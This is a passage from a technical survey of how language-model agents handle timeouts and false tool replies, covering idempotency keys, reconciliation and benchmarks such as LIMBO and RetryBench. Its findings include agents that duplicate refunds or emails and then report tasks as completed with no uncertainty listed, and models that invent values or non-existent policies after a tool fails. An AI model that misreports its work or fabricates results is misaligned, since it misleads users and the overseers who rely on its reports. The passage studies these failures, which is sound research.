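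These models did much better when given a recommended next step. It is less clear that the planner's search caused the improvement, because no model was given advice based on simple rules, and simple rules had led to as many certificates as the planner in the first test. Stronger models may also need less help. Both models were limited to 96 output tokens per proposal, and the cases came from task families that Zhu and colleagues had already used to develop the method.

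### The assumption of a known model

For each case, the controller receives a finite list of possible states, with the times at which waiting requests may commit and the outcomes of any future attempts. The only thing it doesn't know is which possibility is true. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a service's description of its capabilities normally provides much less information than this.

If the controller's list of possible states leaves out what really happened, it can make a mistake without noticing. Suppose the original refund will commit at second 300, a possibility not on the list. When a read at second 215 returns no refunds, the only state left is the one in which the request vanished, so the controller allows a second refund. The service pays it and confirms the payment. The remaining state now meets the goal, so the controller issues a certificate and stops. At second 300, the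 original refund also goes through. A read after second 420 would show both refunds and contradict the model, but the controller has already stopped checking.

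## Idempotency keys and reconciliation

An *idempotency key* lets the shop's agent retry the refund without first finding out what happened to the original request. Before sending anything, the harness creates an identifier for the refund and attaches it to every request for that refund. The payment service carries out at most one of those requests. Zhu and colleagues' controller needed a complete list of what might have happened, including how late a request could commit. A key removes that need, but only if the service supports it.

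The idea behind idempotency keys is older than language-model agents. Birrell and Nelson's sequence numbers protected a single remote call in much the same way, but a key covers every call made for one intended action. Xu notes that Helland's *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012) discusses how stable identities make operations safe to retry. Li cites guidance from Stripe and AWS.

### A keyed refund, step by step

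1. The harness creates a key for the refund and saves it to disk.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
3. The service looks up the key and doesn't find it. It makes the refund and stores the key together with its reply.
4. The network loses the reply, and the harness times out.
5. The harness sends the request again with the same key.
6. The service finds the key and returns the stored reply without paying again.

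The harness has to save the idempotency key before it sends a refund request, because it might crash afterward. If it lost the key and made a new one after restarting, the service would treat the retry as a separate refund.

In step 3, the service must store the refund and the key atomically. If it records the refund first and crashes before storing the key, it treats the retry as a new request and the customer gets 80 dollars. If it stores the key first and crashes before making the refund, the retry may get a success reply although the customer has received nothing. A database transaction prevents both errors when the refund and the key are in the same database. If a bank has to move the money, one transaction can't cover both companies' systems, so the payment service needs a key that the bank will recognise.

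The stored key and reply form a *completion record*. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a system that keeps such records for a storage service. According to Xu, RIFL records the identity and result of each request so that it executes exactly once.

The retry may also arrive while the service is still working on the original request. The service can make the retry wait or reply that the refund is in progress, but it must not start a second refund.

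Li modelled the billing keys in LIMBO on Stripe's rules. If a repeated key comes with the same parameters, the service returns the original charge. If the parameters differ, it rejects the request, which catches a caller that reuses an old key for a new payment.

### Why the same key is enough

Li's Proposition 1 showed that observation alone can't guarantee exactly-once execution when a request may commit late. Proposition 2 shows that idempotency keys can provide this guarantee if the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. A caller that keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement then achieves exactly-once execution in all five outcome states.

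Every copy of the request, including a late original and any redelivered copy, has the same key, so at most one copy has an effect. The caller stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy has had an effect by then.

| What became of the first request | What happens with the same key |
|---|---|
| Absent | The retry makes the refund. |
| Committed | The retry gets the stored reply. |
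| Late | Whichever copy the service processes first makes the refund, and the other does nothing. |
| Partial | The retry completes the remaining items. |
| Duplicated | The second delivery does nothing. |

In the earlier example of a late original, a service that checked keys would make the payment when the retry arrived at 60 seconds and ignore the original when it arrived at 90. The agent still can't tell whether the original was lost or delayed, but retrying is correct in both cases.

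The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The service stores the key and the effect atomically, and a crash doesn't erase them.
- The service keeps the key until the last copy of the request has arrived.
- An interrupted batch can resume. If the service marks the key as used after crediting three of five customers, the retry will never reach the other two.
- A reply eventually gets through. Otherwise the customer still gets at most one refund, but the caller keeps retrying and never learns the result.
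- An acknowledgement means that the effect is in place, not just that the request is in a queue.

If the service saves "internal error" as the outcome for a key, every retry with that key returns the same error. The caller then has to check whether the refund took effect before it can safely try again with a new key.

### How keys fail

Li tested idempotency keys by changing LIMBO to accept one for every write that was unsafe to repeat. Across four models, duplicates after late commits fell from 61% of runs to 9%, and duplicates after redelivery fell from 74% to 7%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying. Among retries after late commits, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries that used a new key caused one; in one of these, the agent had added "-retry1" to the old key. Of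 the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate, because the service couldn't connect the two requests.

Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. To do this, the harness must detect when two calls are meant to perform the same action. A common shortcut is to hash the call's arguments into a short code and use that as the key. Identical calls then have the same key even after the harness restarts. But if the model first writes "Your refund has been issued" and then rewords it as "We've issued your refund" on a retry, the hashes differ and the customer gets two emails. The shortcut can also block an action the shop wants. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of 40 dollars for the same order, both calls have the same arguments and therefore the same key, so the service pays only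 once.

Key expiry causes a different failure. Suppose the payment service deletes keys after 24 hours, the network loses a reply on Friday, and a scheduled job retries on Monday. The service no longer has the key and pays again. To prevent this, it has to keep keys for longer than the longest possible delay, so the unknown bound from Proposition 1 matters here too. It is easier to deal with here because storing a key for a month is much more practical than making an agent wait a month.

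Finally, a service may ignore the key, just as most services in SilentProbe's side test ignored an undeclared field. The agent would get an ordinary success reply and treat retries as safe.

### Adding keys to every service in a benchmark

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how much this last failure matters in 12 simulated workflows, including subscription renewals and software releases. Each trial paired a normal run with one in which the service carried out the action but the agent never received the reply. The recovery rate counts only pairs whose normal run succeeded, so it excludes tasks the model couldn't do anyway.

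The harness attached a hash of the task, tool and arguments as an idempotency key. Three of the 12 services checked keys. Three others made repeats harmless by other means; for example, one database refused to create the same structure twice. The other six had no protection against repeats. In the main study, which used two small Llama models, retries with keys produced duplicates in all 400 trials on five of those six services. For subscription renewals, where the service checked keys, recovery rose from 40% without keys to 100% with them.

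Sah and colleagues then ran two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models' recovery rate was 21.5% with plain retries and 33.2% with keys. After the researchers added server-side deduplication to all 12 workflows, the models recovered in 741 of 762 eligible trials (97.2%), and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model gave an invalid response before calling any tool. In the other four, the service correctly suppressed the duplicate, but the model failed to complete the next step.

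The experiment gives strong evidence that the keys had failed because the services didn't support them. It doesn't test whether that support would survive a server crash, because the simulated services kept their keys in memory and only for one run.

Sah and colleagues also interrupted four workflows partway through an action. Retries with keys recovered in none of 315 eligible trials, and they conclude that a key on each call can't repair a multi-step action. However, none of the four services checked keys, so the result doesn't show what would happen with the kind of service Proposition 2 assumes, which could resume the action.

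### Old attempts that finish after the retry

Some tools accept no key because repeating them seems harmless. For instance, writing the same text to a file twice should leave the same file as writing it once. An operation is idempotent when doing it twice in a row has the same result as doing it once. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) shows that idempotence isn't enough to make a retry harmless if the original attempt can finish after the retry.

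Suppose *A* sets a customer's discount to 10% and *B* raises it to 20%. The agent's first attempt at *A* times out, so the agent retries *A* and then does *B*. If the first attempt now takes effect, the operations have run in the order *A*, *B*, *A* instead of *A*, *B*, and the discount drops back to 10%.

A late copy of an operation *A* is harmless after another operation *B* if running *A*, then *B*, then *A* again has the same result as running *A* and then *B*. Li calls this condition *absorption*. For example, if *A* and *B* each create the same record only when none exists, the late copy finds a record and does nothing. But if *B* deletes the record, the late copy creates it again. If *A* is idempotent and the condition holds for each later operation separately, a late copy is harmless after the whole sequence.

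A retry can cause trouble even without a later operation. The Model Context Protocol's reference file server marks its `write_file` tool as idempotent, but the tool first empties an existing file and then writes the new text. Li delayed the steps to produce this sequence:

1. The original attempt opens the file and pauses.
2. The harness times out and retries. The retry writes "AO" and returns success.
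3. The original resumes and empties the file.
4. The original writes "AO".

Between steps 3 and 4, the file is empty although the agent has already received a success reply. This happened in all three tests with unguarded retries, and a check of the final file would have missed it. In another test, the agent wrote "B-EXPANDED" after the retry, and the old attempt then overwrote the first two characters, leaving "AOEXPANDED".

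The first problem occurred in real software for version control and document storage. A delayed `git add`, which marks a change for the next commit, took effect after an acknowledged `git reset` and undid it. A tool can also return a normal reply before the work is finished. In a browser test, the page waited five seconds after a click to save its change, but the click tool returned success before then.

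Waiting for the original call to finish prevents these errors, but only if its reply arrives. When Li suppressed the reply, the waiting policy completed none of the nine workflows. Unguarded retries completed all nine, but three of them incorrectly. A third policy, which went ahead only where absorption made the late copy harmless, completed six correctly and reported the other three as ambiguous.

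Li chose six tools, one of which couldn't run, and deliberately delayed their earlier attempts. The tests therefore show that the errors are possible but don't measure how common they are. An idempotency key can prevent them if the service checks it when the effect takes place, not only when the request arrives.

### Preventing duplicates without learning the outcome

A key prevents duplicate refunds, but the shop also needs to know whether the refund happened at all. If the harness crashes after sending the request, its log will contain a refund request with no result, whether or not the customer was paid. *Reconciliation* settles this by comparing the caller's record with evidence from the service.

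Xu tested the two safeguards separately in November 2026, using an agent runtime and a simulated service on one machine. Two models had supplied 96 responses in advance, and Xu replayed these so that every configuration received the same requests. The requests added an alert, updated a ticket, or moved a case to a new status if it had the expected old one. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with ten classes of fault:

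1. Invalid or outdated permission
2. A crash after the runtime logged the planned action
3. A crash after the runtime marked the action as in progress, but before any effect
4. A lost or delayed reply after the effect
5. A crash after the effect, but before the runtime logged it as complete
6. A failure to save the evidence of what happened
7. A failure to log completion
8. A pause or forced stop
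9. A replayed or duplicated request
10. Tampering with the evidence

The simplest of the four main configurations ran actions even without valid permission. The second rejected those actions, and the third added durable permissions and an ordinary log. The fourth, the full runtime, added a durable action log, keys that the service checked, reconciliation, and evidence sealed against tampering. Three further versions each removed one part of the full runtime, either the action log and its related functions, reconciliation, or the sealing.

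| Configuration | Repeated effects | Ambiguous after a class 5 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler runtimes | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without the action log | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

The first, second and last rows count repeated effects from crashes in class 5 and repeated requests in class 9. Xu couldn't confirm that the original trials triggered the lost or delayed replies in class 4, so ran a follow-up. In the follow-up, each simpler runtime repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, compared with none for the full runtime. Case changes never repeated, because the service rejected the second request once the case's status had changed.

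In the last row, every effect happened once, but the runtime couldn't confirm any of them. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2. A caller following Li's policy would resend the request with the same key and learn the result from the reply. Xu's runtime instead reports a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous, so it couldn't determine the result without reconciliation.

Retrying a request isn't always a suitable way to find out whether the original succeeded. If the original request was lost and the shop has cancelled the refund since the crash, a retry would make an unwanted payment. An auditor who reads the trace a month later can't use a retry to find out what happened either. Both cases need a read-only query, which can use the idempotency key as its identifier if the service allows lookups by key.

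After a crash, Xu's runtime first looks for a saved record of the completed action. If it finds none, it asks the service, which can report that the effect occurred, that it didn't, or that its status is unknown. If the status is unknown, the action stays unresolved. The ten fault classes don't include a request that waits in a queue and commits after this check, so the study doesn't test what happens when a "no effect" reply is correct at first but later becomes false.

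Reconciliation also needs the action log to identify which actions to check. Without the log, all 170 effects in one comparison had no final record in the runtime, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials rather than all 300.

These safeguards reduced throughput. The full runtime completed 3 operations per second on Windows and 42 on Linux, compared with about 21 and 319 for the simplest one. It also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so failures to save that evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

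The 7,513 trials per system came from only 24 cases, and Xu built both the runtime and the service. The counts are therefore weak evidence of failure rates elsewhere, but they do show that a system can prevent every duplicate and still fail to establish what it has done.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, the standard request metadata has no field for an idempotency key. It covers the protocol version, the client and its capabilities, progress updates and logging. Each request has an identifier, but this identifies a single message, so it doesn't connect a retry to the original request.

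The protocol's 2025 versions define an annotation, `idempotentHint`, that lets a server declare a tool safe to repeat. Li points out that the hint is only advisory. It doesn't make the server store keys or results, and the `write_file` tests show that a tool can have the hint and still be unsafe to retry while an earlier attempt is running.

A tool's author can still add a key as an ordinary argument and pass it to the service. This fits the 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, which removed sessions and has servers that need to connect several calls use explicit identifiers passed as tool arguments (*Key Changes*, 2026). But without a standard name for the key, a harness can't recognise it across tools and fill it in automatically.

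Li recommends that protocols add a standard idempotency-key argument for tools that are unsafe to repeat, a declared status query for every write, and documented limits on how long a write can take to become visible and how long a request can remain in flight.

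## How language-model agents act on ambiguous and false replies

If a tool accepts no idempotency key, what happens after a timeout depends on whether the agent repeats the request, checks whether it went through, waits, asks a person, or carries on with the task. Several studies from 2026 measured which of these actions agents choose and how often the choice causes a duplicate.

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) introduced a design that later studies built on. As Li describes it, Sun gave agents the same timeout in two versions of each task, using tasks from 81 software-engineering templates. The service had committed the request in one version but not in the other. A blind retry without a stable key duplicates the effect in the first version and completes the task in the second, so testing both shows whether an agent handled the timeout well or happened to get the version where a blind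 retry works. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun didn't include stale reads or partial batches.

### How LIMBO tests agents

Li's LIMBO, the source of many of the definitions above, extends this design to harder faults. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents work through twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two social networks, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. They can also let simulated time pass, or ask an on-call operator who knows what the services did and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, agents file a report in which they give a status and list any operations whose outcome they aren't sure about.

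LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault:

- four timeouts, in which the service never executes the request, executes it at once, executes it 90 seconds after it was sent, or executes it after a variable delay
- two identical server errors, one from before the commit and one from after it
- a batch that times out halfway through
- a request that the transport delivers twice, with an ordinary success reply
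- four errors after which nothing has happened, such as "too many requests"

Li tested nine models from five providers in 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task, and graded every episode against the effect ledger. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, where each model ran in a minimal harness.

| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading server error or partial batch | Late commit (90 seconds) | Redelivery |
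|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. Together they duplicated only 0.5% of writes after a timeout with a lost acknowledgement, because they nearly always read the data back before acting. After a misleading server error, they duplicated 8%. For MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the corresponding rates were 18% and 47%. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error after sending an email, immediately sent it again and reported the task as completed. GPT-4.1 finished only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.

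When the service had not executed the request, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and caused a duplicate in 0.6%, so the frontier models were not simply reluctant to act.

### Late commits and redelivery

The frontier models' duplicate rate rose to 56% under late commits and 74% under redelivery, but the two figures have different causes.

The redelivery rate is nearly the same for eight of the nine models. An agent can prevent this kind of duplicate only by attaching a key to the first request, and most writes in LIMBO don't accept one. Of the writes that Li lists as exposed to faults, about three-quarters (by this report's count) neither accept a key nor are harmless to repeat. The 74% therefore mostly reflects the mix of tools in LIMBO, and a benchmark with more keyed tools would give a lower number for the same models.

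The models differed more when a call took effect after it had timed out (a late commit), and checking often didn't help. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to post a release announcement on LinkedIn. The request timed out, so the agent listed the account's recent posts and then published the announcement again. It listed the posts once more, opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. The original post went live 90 seconds after the agent had sent it.

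In 297 episodes, the agent sent the request again within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these produced a duplicate. Agents that waited longer did worse. All 123 that waited at least 60 seconds before repeating the write caused a duplicate, and nearly all of them were using services with slow reads. They waited as long as the documentation said a new record might take to appear, but they counted from the error. The lag starts when the request commits, and they couldn't tell when that was. For example, with a 30-second timeout and the mail folder's 120-second lag, such an agent checks 150 seconds after making the request, but an email that goes out at 90 seconds doesn't appear until 210 seconds.

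In the 84 episodes where the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly one effect. Never repeating was the right choice only because the original write always arrived, which an agent can't know in advance (the dilemma in Li's Proposition 1).

The frontier models' 56% also depends on LIMBO's choice of a 90-second delay. If late requests usually took effect within five seconds, an agent would find most of them with an ordinary read-back.

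### How much depends on the model and how much on the tool

Li used a Shapley decomposition to estimate what determines whether a duplicate occurs. This method divides a statistical model's explanatory power among several factors. The "contract" in the table is the tool's specified inputs and behavior, such as whether it takes a key, whether repeated calls are harmless and how current its reads are.

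| Factor | Share when an immediate read can reveal the outcome | Share when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

A better model helps a great deal with lost acknowledgements but very little with late commits and redelivery. The exact shares depend on which models and tools are compared. In another experiment, which used only strong models, the model's share for the first group of faults fell to 39% because those models differed very little.

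Li added the split between the two groups of faults after preregistering the study, and labels it exploratory. The preregistered analysis pooled them and attributed 36% to the contract, 9% to the model and 56% to the kind of fault. The split makes theoretical sense, but nobody has yet confirmed it on a new set of tasks.

Li had also predicted that the harness would account for at least 10%, but this was wrong. Under the same faults, the duplicate rate was 26% for the minimal harness, 27% for GitHub Copilot CLI, 29% for Hermes and 30% for Codex CLI. However, Li restricted the last three to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same instructions, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses.

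### A stale read can be worse than no read

For writes that were unsafe to repeat, agents caused duplicates in 28% of episodes when the service had up-to-date reads and 31% when its reads lagged. When the service offered no way to read back, the rate was 13%. These figures combine lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches.

Frontier models asked the operator in 87% of episodes where they couldn't check whether a call had taken effect. When agents could check, they did so and trusted the result, even when the read was too early to show the effect. After a lost acknowledgement, agents that read before repeating the write duplicated it in 13.4% of cases when reads lagged behind writes and 0.8% when they didn't.

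This result doesn't justify removing read functions from services. The 13% comes from a single tool, which posts to one social network, and the operator's answer is always true. Asking the operator also takes 15 minutes, long enough for a request with a 90-second delay to commit. A real colleague who checked the same stale list immediately would be much less useful.

When Li removed every statement about slow reads from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% on matched episodes.

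### Waiting compared with keys

Li then tested a wrapper that holds back any repeat of an uncertain write. The wrapper waits until a set time plus the documented lag has passed since the original request, then checks for the original write and lets the repeat through only if it finds nothing. The table compares the wrapper with the ordinary tools and with a version of LIMBO in which every unsafe write accepts a key. The last column shows the average simulated time per episode.

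| Policy | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, variable delay | Minutes per episode, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 60 seconds, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait an hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Agent alone, keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |

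Waiting works better than keys when the delay is short and has a known limit, because some agents still forget to attach a key to the first request. But when delays can reach two hours, even a one-hour wait works worse than keys and takes about 55 times as long. Li also tested a wrapper that used hidden information to wait exactly as long as each request needed. It reached 99% under variable delays and took an average of 19.5 minutes per episode.

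Agents used idempotency keys with little encouragement. When every unsafe write accepted a key, they attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

### Automatic retries and safety wrappers

Many client libraries repeat a failed request automatically. Li imitated this with a wrapper that retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times without telling the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because when an acknowledgement was lost, the wrapper repeated the completed action before the model could check whether it had gone through.

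Such retries also leave the trace incomplete. If a library below the harness had retried the 40-dollar refund, steps 1 and 2 would appear as one refund call with one success reply. The customer could still have received 80 dollars, but the trace would lack the timeout that should make a reader suspect a duplicate refund.

A more careful wrapper, which Li calls the guard, attaches keys where the tool accepts them and checks before allowing a retry of an uncertain write. It checks again after the documented lag, blocks repeats it can't verify, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. The guard raised the exactly-once success rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models tested, from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%.

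With the guard, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate in late-commit episodes rose from 50% to 71%. The guard included a notice to the model that any identical retry would be verified first. With the guard, the model retried more often and asked the operator for help in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%. The guard's check couldn't detect waiting requests either.

Advice in the prompt had a smaller effect. Five sentences telling the agent that a timed-out call may have succeeded, and that it should check before repeating anything, raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 67%. They hardly changed the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which already checked before repeating calls.

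### How far the LIMBO results carry over

Tasks in LIMBO normally end with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six models and compared matching episodes. On faults that a read can resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. Late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%. Ordinary users rarely say that an email should be sent only once, so the main results probably understate how often agents duplicate work in practice.

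Agents also showed no sign of being more careful with irreversible writes. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write, such as sending an email, in 9.6% of episodes without checking whether the first attempt had succeeded. The rate for reversible writes was 6.3%, and the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

Li built LIMBO and ran the study alone. All the services are simulated, although their rules follow documented industry practice, and Li reached every model through a single gateway with default settings. The experiments on waiting, on keys for every write and on the missing sentence were added to the original plan, so Li labels them exploratory. The large differences, such as the effect of keys, are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences between models with similar scores deserve less weight, since there were only twelve task templates and the late-commit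 rates have wide margins of error. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 25%, for example, has a 95% interval from 13% to 42%.

### Separating a justified retry from a lucky one

In LIMBO, each episode takes place in one hidden world, so an agent that retries without evidence sometimes scores well by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) removes this luck by asking a model for one decision after a timeout, then replaying that decision in every hidden world that fits what the model was told.

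In the main setup, a query after the timeout has found nothing. Three possible situations are consistent with this result, and the table shows how many effects each choice produces.

| Decision | The original ended without effect | The original will still commit | The original committed, but the read was stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
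| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report completion | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying without the right key works in the first world, so a test that used only that world would count it as a success. Liu and colleagues instead ask whether the evidence permitted the retry. Let *a* be the proposed retry, including any key, *o* the observation and *c* the tool's stated guarantees. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of worlds that fit both. The retry is admissible if:

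Protected(*a*, *c*) or, for every *w* in *W*(*o*, *c*), Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*)

A retry is safe only if the idempotency key guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or if the original request has ended without effect in every possible world. If the original might still commit in even one of those worlds, a retry without that guarantee is unsafe. RetryBench applies this test afterwards to grade a model, whereas Zhu and colleagues' controller applies a similar test before it acts.

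In RetryBench, the model makes only one decision, and waiting yields no new information. The benchmark therefore leaves out anything the model might have learned later.

### The effect of how a key is described

Liu and colleagues used this scoring to test how easily a model confuses two keys. The prompt included the original request's key and an explanation that only the same key would prevent a duplicate. Some versions also included a second key that offered no protection, and the researchers varied only its description. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 40 decisions per description.

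| Description of the extra key | Retried with the valid key | Retried without protection | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The correct choice was the same throughout, but calling the extra key a "recovery key" led the model to use it 11 times and give up 19 times. Other wordings gave similar results: Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with three more "recovery key" phrases, compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral phrases. Every unprotected retry used the extra key shown.

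The "candidate" row also shows why the replay matters. If the original request had always ended without effect, 21 of the 40 decisions would have produced exactly one effect, but only 10 of those 21 were justified. Counting only duplicates would also be misleading. Neither the "alternative" nor the "unrelated" description produced any duplicates, but the model finished the job 39 times with "alternative" and 22 times with "unrelated".

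GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key all 40 times under each of the four descriptions, so the confusion isn't common to all models. The tests used only four software tasks, phrases chosen by the researchers, and models with reasoning switched off, but they show that a tool's wording can affect safety even when its guarantees are explicit. For instance, a tool that returns old keys in its logs should identify the operation each key belongs to.

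The order of the options also affected how often models retried. In a second study, where the models were offered no key and weren't told how reliable the query was, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks. Liu and colleagues don't claim that retrying less was better there, since the models hadn't been told what an empty result meant.

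A model's choice in a single-decision test may not predict what it does during a long task. In RetryBench's supplementary single-decision test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 calls. In LIMBO, a model of the same name caused duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and settings differ. RetryBench offers "unresolved" as one of a few options, while a LIMBO agent has a list of work to finish in up to 40 tool calls.

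### Plausible values that are wrong

A timeout shows the agent that something went wrong, but tools can also fail silently. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers without any error message. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy dropped well below what they achieved with no calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to check its output, helped several of them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step.

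An agent in the middle of a long task has less information for checking a tool's reply than a model using a calculator, which can do the sum itself. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models in this situation on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including file systems, travel bookings and share trading. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test software introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault returned an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth, silent corruption, let the call succeed but changed the returned value, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

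| Condition | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The last row is a false-alarm rate, which makes the result in the middle row less impressive. If agents would have raised an alarm in 26.8% of the corrupted trials even with correct values, the wrong value alerted them in only about 44% of the rest.

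Agents detected the three explicit errors at rates within a percentage point of each other, although the errors required different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content a tool returns. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two models that got this line, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

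Each reasoning model also had a counterpart from the same family without extended reasoning. The reasoning models detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates were about the same. These results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs and one reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text.

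Kraishan used a language model to judge from the agent's text whether the agent had noticed the problem, and the model's labels agreed with a human's in 86% of a sample. Because the model saw only the text, an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as missing it. Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment, because agents often read a value only to report it. A grader who looked only at the final state would miss most of the harm from wrong values.

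Kraishan's corrupted calls carried out their actions and then returned altered data. Some of the alterations conflicted with something the agent already knew, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. A bare "success" for a refund that never happened contains no such conflict, so the 58.8% shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent would spot a false return for a refund.

### What agents tell the user when a tool returns nothing usable

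*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolates an agent's decision about what to tell the user after a tool fails. In its benchmark, the model must call a tool to get a value it can't get any other way, such as an account balance, but the tool always returns something unusable. A response counts as dishonest if the model states a value that the tool's reply doesn't support, or declines to give one but invents a reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist.

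Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, gave dishonest responses in 14.1% of 688 cases under an ordinary prompt. The rate depended largely on the status field. No responses were dishonest when the tool returned "error", but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value redacted, and 23.3% were when the value was garbled. The rate was only 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for replies cut off before the value, perhaps because it was easier to see that the value was missing.

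Sethi and colleagues found the same weakness in the prompts of nine real agent frameworks, none of which included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. With CrewAI's prompt, the dishonesty rate was 24.7%.

Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result left rates of 4.5% and 6.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the first instruction naming a state that the model can report instead of answering.

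The result is promising for such a small change, but every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so the study doesn't show how often the new line would lead a model to reject a good value. A person checked only 30 of the labels, and the judge that assigned the rest came from the same family as the main model.

The two-value line would also be wrong for writes. It requires the model to choose "FAILED" after any error, so an agent whose refund request timed out would report a failure, and a reader could conclude that the customer hadn't been paid. A line for writes would need a third value, "UNKNOWN".

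### What the studies measure

The percentages above measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | What the agent can't see | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Shengyao Sun | Whether a timed-out request committed | The agent's response in both versions |
| Li | Whether, when and how often the service executed a request | Effects in the ledger over a whole task |
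| Liu and colleagues | Which of three worlds produced an empty query | Whether the evidence permitted the retry, and its effects in all three worlds |
| Sun and colleagues | That the calculator is broken | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Kraishan | That a returned value is wrong | Whether the agent noticed, changed course and recovered |
| Sethi and colleagues | Often, that a reply marked "ok" is a failure | Whether the response is honest |

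Noticing a fault and handling it safely are separate skills. Kraishan's agents noticed 91.6% of timeouts, but an agent that notices a timeout can still wrongly conclude that the refund failed and issue it again. Kraishan's measure would count this as a successful detection, even though LIMBO would count it as a duplicate. A model could also be honest throughout Sethi and colleagues' benchmark and still cause duplicates in LIMBO, since honesty about a missing value doesn't prevent a second payment.

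### Why the agent's closing report is weak evidence

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, so a person who read only the report would have had no reason to check for a duplicate.

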